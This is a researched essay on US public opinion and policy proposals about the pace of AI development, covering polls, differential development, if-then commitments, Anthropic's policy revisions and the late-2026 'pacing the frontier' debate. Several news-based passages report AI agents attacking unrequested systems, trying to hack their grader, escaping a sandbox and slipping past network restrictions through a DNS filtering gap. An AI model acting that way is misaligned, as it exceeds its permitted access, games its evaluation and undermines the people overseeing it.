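Republicans were slightly ahead on the last question, but the difference could be chance. The gaps are widest on questions that ask people to judge what is happening now, under a Republican president. A Trump supporter who says AI is moving at about the right pace may partly be defending the president. Party loyalty has less bearing on questions about what companies must do before they build something.

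However, some question wordings favor cautious answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred "careful" development to rapid advancement, but few people would say they opposed being careful. The question about smarter-than-human AI used an agree-or-disagree format, and respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The AI Policy Institute also recruited from online panels that anyone could join. It found older voters much more concerned about AI than younger ones, while AP-NORC found more worry about pace among people under 30 than among people over 60. That mismatch could come from the wording or the sample, and it is a reason not to rely on the institute's exact percentages.

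Conditional questions can also hide a dispute. Two people may agree that companies must show they can control an AI system before building it, but disagree about who should judge. Bipartisan majority support for testing might therefore not last once a tester is chosen. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were about 33 and 54 percent.

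### When voters follow their party

Voters might take sides more firmly if party leaders did. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested how this happens in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). Participants read about offshore oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. The researchers varied the strength of the arguments on each side.

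Some participants received no information about the parties. A second group learned that one party tended to support the proposal and the other to oppose it, but that the parties were fairly close and had members on both sides. A third group learned the same party positions, but was told that the parties were far apart and each was united.

People in the first two groups generally favored the side with the stronger argument. People in the third group tended to follow their own party even when its argument was weaker, and they became more confident in their opinions. The party positions were the same in the second and third groups, so the description of the parties as polarized made arguments matter less.

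American politics on AI still looks more like the second group's version, because both parties have prominent members on each side. If the finding carries over, a good argument for testing or pausing AI can still persuade people in both parties, but journalists could weaken it just by describing AI as a partisan fight. The finding may not carry over, because oil drilling and immigration were already familiar party issues. An experiment on one occasion also can't show how long the effect lasts.

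An equivalent test for AI speed would tell a random half of Republicans that Trump opposes a slowdown and compare their answers with the other half's. Without such a test, ordinary polls offer some hints. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Yet 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans in the same survey put safety ahead of innovation.

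Many Republicans may not have received a clear cue from Trump. In that survey, 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved of his AI policy, although virtually none were unsure about his performance as president. When asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42 percent said innovation, 28 percent said safety and the rest didn't know. Their confusion is understandable, since he had promised to free the industry and then restricted its newest models. If he took a simpler position and repeated it, the gap could widen quickly.

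### Wrong guesses about the other side

People often overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra found in 2016 that Americans saw the public as more divided by party than it was, and misjudged the other party more than their own. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found in 2018 that people also misjudge who belongs to each party. On average, respondents thought 38 percent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was about 2 percent.

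People seem likely to make the same mistake about AI. Someone who knows the Republican view mainly from Andreessen and Sacks would probably not guess that most Republicans think AI is developing too fast. A pollster could test this by asking Democrats to estimate that share and comparing their answers with the 54 percent AP-NORC found.

Correcting such mistakes helps somewhat. When Ahler and Sood told people who the other party's supporters really were, they saw those supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2021) studied more than 10,000 people in 26 countries and found that people generally overestimated how much the other side disliked their group's proposals. Learning the truth made them less likely to think their opponents simply wanted to obstruct them.

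This remedy has limits. Nicholas Dias and colleagues reported in 2024 that correcting people's misperceptions of the other party did little to reduce support for undemocratic practices or political violence. Those attitudes are harder to change than an opinion about AI, but the result suggests that people can update a belief about their opponents without behaving differently toward them. Accurate figures might be most useful to a Republican legislator who privately favors AI rules and wrongly thinks voters don't.

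### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys from 25 countries. A median of 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with about half in the United States. A median of 16 percent were more excited, and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, which was the most common answer in 15 countries.

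Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either governments or companies, and was either national or international. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

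People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a much larger difference than for the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. People in China also chose safety more often, but that difference could have been chance. Preferences did not differ between people who placed themselves on the left and those on the right, but people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable leaned more toward safety.

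Choosing between innovation and safety isn't quite the same as choosing between fast and slow, and a single survey can't show whether opinion in any of these countries is becoming more polarized. Still, caution about AI doesn't seem to belong naturally to one end of the political spectrum. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than everyone else. They do much of the public arguing about AI, so the public may seem keener on speed than it is.

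## Differential and conditional positions, and why a speed scale misplaces them

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, more than four-fifths of the voters in each party agreed that companies should show they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it. The question didn't specify what would count as showing it or who would check. Several people and organizations have tried to fill in details like these or to work out which technologies should come first, and one of them started twenty years before e/acc was named.

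### Putting inventions in a safer order

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argues that governments probably can't stop everyone in the world from developing a technology that could make a lot of money. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Bostrom thinks people have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and in what order, than over whether they arrive. He therefore proposes differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up helpful ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

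In biology, for example, this means speeding up vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. No event triggers a change of policy, and Bostrom doesn't name anyone to make the decisions. Anyone who funds or regulates research can apply the idea.

Although Bostrom is known for his warnings about AI, when he applied this principle he listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. He thought people would have to face its dangers sooner or later anyway, and that it could help them survive other threats, such as nanotechnology. Many people who accept the same principle today would delay frontier AI. So a differential position doesn't imply any particular speed for AI until its holder says which dangers matter most and which are likely to come first.

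In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and favoring three kinds that reduce it. They compare this to climate policy, where advances in low-emission technology can limit the harm from fossil fuels. One of the group, the futurist Anders Sandberg, gives examples in a later chapter. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, like the code locks on American nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies protect people without changing the dangerous thing, and substitutes, such as solar power, replace it.

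The approach depends on whether people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes a failure of foresight. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

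Speeding up a protective technology has one practical advantage over a ban. It needs only one willing funder, even if all the others have misjudged the technology, whereas a ban fails if a single developer ignores it.

### Defensive acceleration

In November 2023, about six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a philosophy he called d/acc. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, provided they don't hand more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, cheap tests for airborne viruses, open-source vaccines and more secure software. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity that interviewed him, reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur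 First had launched a program for companies developing such technologies.

Buterin objects to e/acc because it doesn't distinguish between what helps attackers and what helps defenders. He also objects to a general slowdown, because delay does harm and whoever cheats on it will get ahead.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build the defenses he proposes, so someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. His answer starts with legal liability. Users, developers and the companies that offer AI as a service would pay for the harm it does. The owners of equipment that an AI hacks into might also have to pay, which would give them a reason to secure it.

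If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government would find it hard to exempt its own military. The trigger would be signs that a nearly superintelligent system was starting to do things that risked catastrophe. Buterin doesn't specify those signs or name the three bodies. He calls both measures stopgaps, since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

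Vitalik Buterin's philosophy has "acceleration" in its name, yet he proposes an emergency brake that would switch off most of the world's AI chips for longer than the six months that the 2023 pause letter asked for. He doesn't want to use it yet. When Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers in December 2025, Buterin replied that people should instead build a "pause button" for later. The Stocktwits headline *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* is accurate about that week, but a reader who saw only that could easily conclude that he opposes pauses.

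### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay release or further development if they aren't ready. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could offer such a model only in a form that reliably kept even determined users from getting that advice. It would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it.

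A conditional commitment slows nothing down before its trigger is met, which makes it attractive to people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect such models soon can expect strong protections soon, while those who think they will never arrive can expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

The testing is hard because nobody can run the ideal experiment. Researchers would have to give novices some basic equipment and access to the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no access. They could substitute a harmless germ that presents similar difficulties, but such studies are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 just asked models questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these probably can't replace an expert adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it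 can. So a cautious developer acts when a model seems close to the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this kind, under which each company judged its own models. Their promises differed in strength. OpenAI said it would not release a model above one level of risk and would stop developing it above a higher one. Anthropic committed to pausing as needed. Google DeepMind said it would either put its work on hold or "implement additional protocols", which left it more discretion.

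Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would take some of that judgment away from the companies. Qualified third parties would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. Amodei also asks regulators to prepare to approve medicines faster, because AI may produce far more effective drugs than the current process, which typically takes seven or eight years, can handle. He thinks AI may one day resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules. AFP's guide to the camps lists him as a doomer, which doesn't reflect his position on medicines.

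### A ban with conditions for lifting it

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. The statement shows 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) left both conditions out of its headline but gave the safety condition in its first sentence.

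If-then commitments let development continue until someone finds a danger, whereas this proposal stops development first and allows it to restart if there is evidence of safety. The organizers say that other AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, so a signatory can want better medical AI as quickly as possible.

Nobody has said who would decide that the conditions had been met. Scientists could argue for years about how large a majority makes a consensus, and the public might give its approval through an election, a referendum or a series of polls. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, replies that lawmakers can define the terms once there is enough political will for a ban, as they have with other criminal laws. That order is sensible for a petition, but it means that people who would welcome a safe superintelligence and people who hope never to see one can sign the same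 sentence, and they would probably disagree about the definitions. A conditional ban can also become a lasting one, as California's nuclear waste law did when companies had no power to meet its condition. AI companies could fund research that might persuade scientists, but they can't supply the public's consent.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Sandberg's review of past attempts to restrict technologies suggests that bans work best when the necessary equipment is large and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides. Frontier AI does need enormous data centers, but many people clearly want it.

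### Three invented plans

An invented example shows how a speed scale goes wrong. Suppose someone could measure dangerous AI capability and society's protection against it in the same units, with both starting at zero. Capability grows by 10 units a year and protection by 6, so the gap between them widens by 4 units a year. A government is considering three plans:

- Plan A halves both speeds, to 5 and 3.
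- Plan B leaves capability at 10 and raises protection to 9.
- Plan C keeps the original speeds but halts capability when the gap reaches 5, and lets it resume when protection has caught up.

Under plan C, the gap reaches 5 after 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 years, or 15 months. Protection then takes 5 ÷ 6 of a year, or 10 months, to close it, and the cycle starts again.

| | Capability growth per year | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years | Capability after 10 years |
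|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 10 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Plan A | 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Plan B | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Plan C | 10 or 0 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 62.5 |

On a scale from slow to fast, plan A is slow and plan B is as fast as having no plan. But the gap under plan B is always half the gap under plan A, so someone who supported A because it seemed cautious would have picked the more dangerous plan.

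Plan C has no fixed place on the scale. Capability grows as fast as under plan B in month 14 and doesn't grow in month 16. Over a full cycle of 25 months, growth averages 6 units a year, slightly more than under plan A. Supporters of plan C who were asked whether AI was moving too fast might give a different answer every few months without having changed their minds.

The example also shows why people distrust conditional plans. For the first 15 months, plan C is identical to having no plan, so an observer can't tell whether its supporters intend to stop. Plan C also works only if the threshold is right. If serious harm begins at a gap of 4, plan C fails after one year, plan A after two, and plan B after four.

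Few people who want a slowdown would choose plan A as written, because they don't want to slow safety research. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as "slow everything down", but explained that the purpose was for the world to be ready when superintelligence arrives. The world can't get ready if protective work slows down too.

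### Can anyone separate protection from capability?

Plan B assumes that people can speed up protection without speeding up anything else. This is often doubtful in AI. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both defenders who repair them and attackers who exploit them. Sandberg thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad.

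Suppose that in plan B every extra unit of protection brings half a unit of capability with it. Capability then grows by 11.5 units a year and the gap widens by 2.5, which is worse than under plan A. In plan C, the halts would slow the growth of protection if safety researchers need new models to study. If each halt cut that growth from 6 units a year to 3, the halts would last 20 months instead of 10, and capability would average about 4.3 units a year, making plan C slower than plan A when it had looked faster.

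Much protective work is easy to separate, though. Air filters don't help anyone train a better model, and encryption that resists quantum computers doesn't help anyone build one. Even within AI, some safeguards add little capability. Anthropic's filters that block questions about biological weapons don't make the model smarter, although they may make it easier to sell. Sandberg adds that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer. The differential position therefore seems strongest on defenses outside AI and weakest on AI research itself, which the argument about speed mostly concerns.

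One kind of rule doesn't require sorting research by its purpose. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview about slowing AI, mention requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and development. People could keep using AI while new models arrived more slowly. An inspector would have to check what the chips were doing, but not why. The rule would also restrict safety research unless that was exempt, and a company whose researchers rely on AI assistants might try to count those researchers as customers.

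### How companies changed their conditions

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central commitment, which was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outran Anthropic's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

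The policy had some effect. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build its filters against weapons questions, and in May 2025 the company put stricter safeguards into force. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the range of insiders its security had to be able to stop.

A much larger change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. It publishes its more ambitious safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but the goals aren't binding.

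Another reason Anthropic gave should worry anyone who favors conditions: its thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway when it was unsure, but found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to act. In the invented example, a measurement 2 units too low would delay the first halt under plan C from month 15 to month 21.

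The critics were not persuaded. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now regard every lab's safety promises as worthless. The company did announce and explain its loosening of this condition. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in force by July 8, less than five months later, and an outsider checking whether the company has kept its word must first find out which version applied at the time.

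Competition affected the other frameworks too. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In each case, the promise to stop if a model became dangerous had gained a second condition, which no company can meet alone because it depends on what competitors do.

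Laws would be harder to rewrite than company policies. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but that is much weaker than a duty to stop. Amodei's proposal to let the government block a release would go further, and it would take the decision away from people whose company loses money by waiting.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests asking, as another check, what triggers people would have written in 2020. They might well have promised to pause if AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their makers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. The argument is useful because people get used to warning signs. But it is easy to abuse, because nobody knows which triggers people would have chosen, and researchers may have learned that some signs are less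 alarming than they seemed. Anyone who raises a threshold just as a model approaches it ought to be able to explain what they have learned.

### Cover for a race

Some people suspect that conditional positions mainly help companies keep developing AI. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes an agreement under which countries would act once AI systems showed certain dangerous capabilities. One respondent asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. Differential positions can serve the same purpose. Buterin complains that some people who call themselves d/acc openly describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Any company that wants to build superintelligence could also quote Bostrom's 2002 case for getting it early.

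People who hold other positions can also act in bad faith, as Musk showed by signing the pause letter and then starting an AI company. Whether anyone outside a company could make it stop is a better test than the label it uses. Buterin's weekly signatures would pass this test if the three bodies were truly independent. Anthropic's current policy does not pass, although it provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports in some circumstances. *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement by AI company employees that Clark reprints in full in *Import AI 467*, calls for tools that would give society "the option to buy time".

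Tegmark thinks the AI safety community has split into two camps, and that people should choose one instead of looking for a middle position. One camp believes that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own company or country should build it first, as safely as it can. The other believes that nobody should race to build it, because the result would be uncontrollable or would leave most people powerless. Members of both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025 Tegmark personally invited the heads of the American frontier companies to sign the superintelligence statement, and none did.

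Tegmark also dislikes the speed framing. He says people often ask him whether he wants to accelerate or decelerate, and he thinks the question hides the disagreement that matters. He has a point that some choices have only two options. At some point a company either starts training a system that might become superintelligent or it doesn't, and people who haven't said which they want have left the decision to the company.

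Tegmark's two camps are less distinct than he suggests. The statement meant to separate them is itself conditional, since it would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public agreed. Tegmark also wrote that the first camp tends to favor voluntary commitments and the second binding standards like those for medicines. Amodei didn't sign the statement, which puts him in the first camp, but he now wants binding tests modeled on those for aircraft.

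Amodei and Tegmark still differ over what to restrict. Amodei would let companies develop more powerful systems but have the government block the release of any that testers found too dangerous. Tegmark wants companies not to develop superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. They would therefore disagree most about a system whose test results were unclear, as Anthropic's were when it tested its own models for biological risk.

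## What happened to the proposal to pace frontier AI in late 2026

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from the statement by AI company employees, which appeared around the end of July 2026 with more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, defined pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a specified level of capability. Delays of a few weeks and of many years would both fit that definition.

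On September 12, Amodei adopted the phrase for a proposal of his own, somewhere between a halt and an unrestricted race.

### What Amodei asked for in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for acting. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

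He put his main demand in bold: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
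- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders watch its work, so it had not promised to slow that work down if nobody else did. The second step depended on its competitors and partly on governments, because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult. The third depended on China.

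Amodei also explained why he now favored slowing down after seeing little sense in it in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show plenty of the relevant faults, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to people who asked what anyone would do with a pause, but it leaves "adequate" time undefined, and the term could mean almost anything until somebody sets a standard.

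### Who answered, and when

Two of the positions that people compared with Amodei's came before his essay. A plan from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic House member from Texas, was already in the news on September 3. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and threaten violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. His support for Amodei the next day was therefore less of a change in position than it seemed.

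*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply of September 12, in which he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators too. Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology business. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. Altman later added that pacing doesn't mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

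Trump answered on September 13, during a visit to Ireland. He blamed the new safety warnings on "a lot of negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." The same weekend, David Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought the frontier was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made a similar argument on television on September 13 and rejected an emergency moratorium. But he was more open than Sacks, saying he would call a vote "if we had the solution" and wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs to meet first.

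Sacks had a fair point about sincerity, since a company that really fears its next model can decline to build it. But Anthropic had already answered that if one lab paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing, as quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). The disagreement is partly about how other labs would respond. A lone pause would gain very little time if they caught up within weeks, but it might gain a lot if they followed the leader's example.

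At least one Republican, Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, had said by September 14 that Amodei's warning convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Basu points out that Michigan is a swing state, so Rogers may also have been thinking about voters. His statement gives a reason for slowing down but doesn't mention the evaluators.

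In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published on September 17, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to who would be in charge. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei means what he says. But Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, and Karpf thinks no industry can be trusted to restrain itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because a government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that evaluators on equal pay would depend on money from people invested in the company.

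Karpf also thinks nobody can read the essay neutrally, because readers who see Amodei as the good AI executive will find responsible leadership in it and those who see him as a huckster will find more hucksterism. This division is different from the one over speed, and it may have mattered as much. Someone who distrusts Amodei has a reason to reject his plan whether they want AI to go faster or slower. In a September 16 opinion column, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that a costly race to build the biggest model might simply be a bad sales pitch.

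On September 22, Rao published his accelerationist case for a slower pace. Other accelerationists might well accept it for fear that one serious accident would bring much harsher rules than Amodei's. Rao's case also fits poorly with Sacks's view that big companies want to impose pacing on their rivals.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had stopped some of its work before Amodei wrote anything about pacing. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside.

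OpenAI paused frontier model training a second time after an incident on September 20. During training, an agent tasked with finding information got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI added blocking controls at two layers of protection and abandoned the training run. Its public products kept working normally.

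OpenAI announced the pause on September 25 in a document that had "pacing" in its title. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that the pause was the second in three months. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An outsider couldn't have used this condition to predict when the pause would end or to tell whether OpenAI had met it.

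According to 北京商报, OpenAI planned to start a new training run with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task, and it did not rule out further pauses. But in September, people following the debate could rely only on the company's assurance that it would know when it was ready.

On September 28, OpenAI also said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which made unauthorized behavior a bigger concern. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In a story carried by the Associated Press, Beaumont presented the decision as part of an industry push to slow development "until safety measures can catch up", so the coverage did include a condition, though a loose one.

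### The second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed that. He still wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

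This time he proposed five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they started training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
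- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that passed certain capability thresholds would be blocked unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The last principle replaced a vaguer idea from September, when Amodei had suggested either thresholds like these or limits on the computing power companies could use for capabilities research. He now preferred thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a limit on computing only slows the company down. Parekh observes that the powers to test and block would together come close to a license to train. He considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay and thinks it received the least attention.

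Amodei was now asking for an agency that could overrule his own company, which also answers part of Karpf's objection. He wanted any federal law to mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei about the states and about keeping companies legally liable for harm. But he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and that the company is racing to build it.

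Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. One was to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable, though safety and security researchers could use it immediately. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

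Suppose a company has just finished a new model and needs 100 units of research to build the one after it. Its researchers do one unit a day with the old model and two a day with the new one. They finish in 50 days if they can use the new model immediately, 57 if they must wait 14 days, 80 if they must wait 60, and 95 if they must wait 90. In this example, Anthropic's own 14-day rule would delay the next model by a week, and the 60-to-90-day rule it wants for everyone would delay it by a month to six weeks.

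The table lists the main steps that the two companies announced from September on, and what would end or change each one.

| Step | Announced | What would end or change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | September 25 | OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | The model meets OpenAI's safety standard |
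| Anthropic delays training its next model from November until at least January | November 30 | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |
| Anthropic pauses the general release of new frontier models | November 30 | Its filters against misuse improve |
| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of capability research | November 30 | 14 days pass, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait |

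Every step had some condition, and the company would decide whether it had been met. Only the 14-day wait had a test that any two people would be sure to apply the same way. Amodei called Anthropic's steps experiments, so the company could also drop them. Still, the training delay was a real sacrifice. Amodei pointed out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is a large part of such a lead. The delay also shows that Sacks was partly right, because a company did slow itself down without a law.

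Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a threshold can be a real limit if somebody enforces it. But as Parekh notes, OpenAI didn't name an enforcer or specify a waiting period.

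### Eleven headlines

Eleven news stories give a rough idea of how the proposal reached the public. Three appeared within days of the first essay and eight on November 30. The sample excludes opinion columns and counts two versions of an Axios story as one.

Three headlines were about slowing AI in general. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quoted him later in the headline calling it a "warning sign that we need to slow down". Basu's headline described Washington's choice as "Let 'er rip vs. hit the brakes". A TechCrunch headline, found in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), ended with "to slow the frontier".

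Seven headlines, all from November, were about a particular delay, pause or limit:

- Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) led with the training delay.
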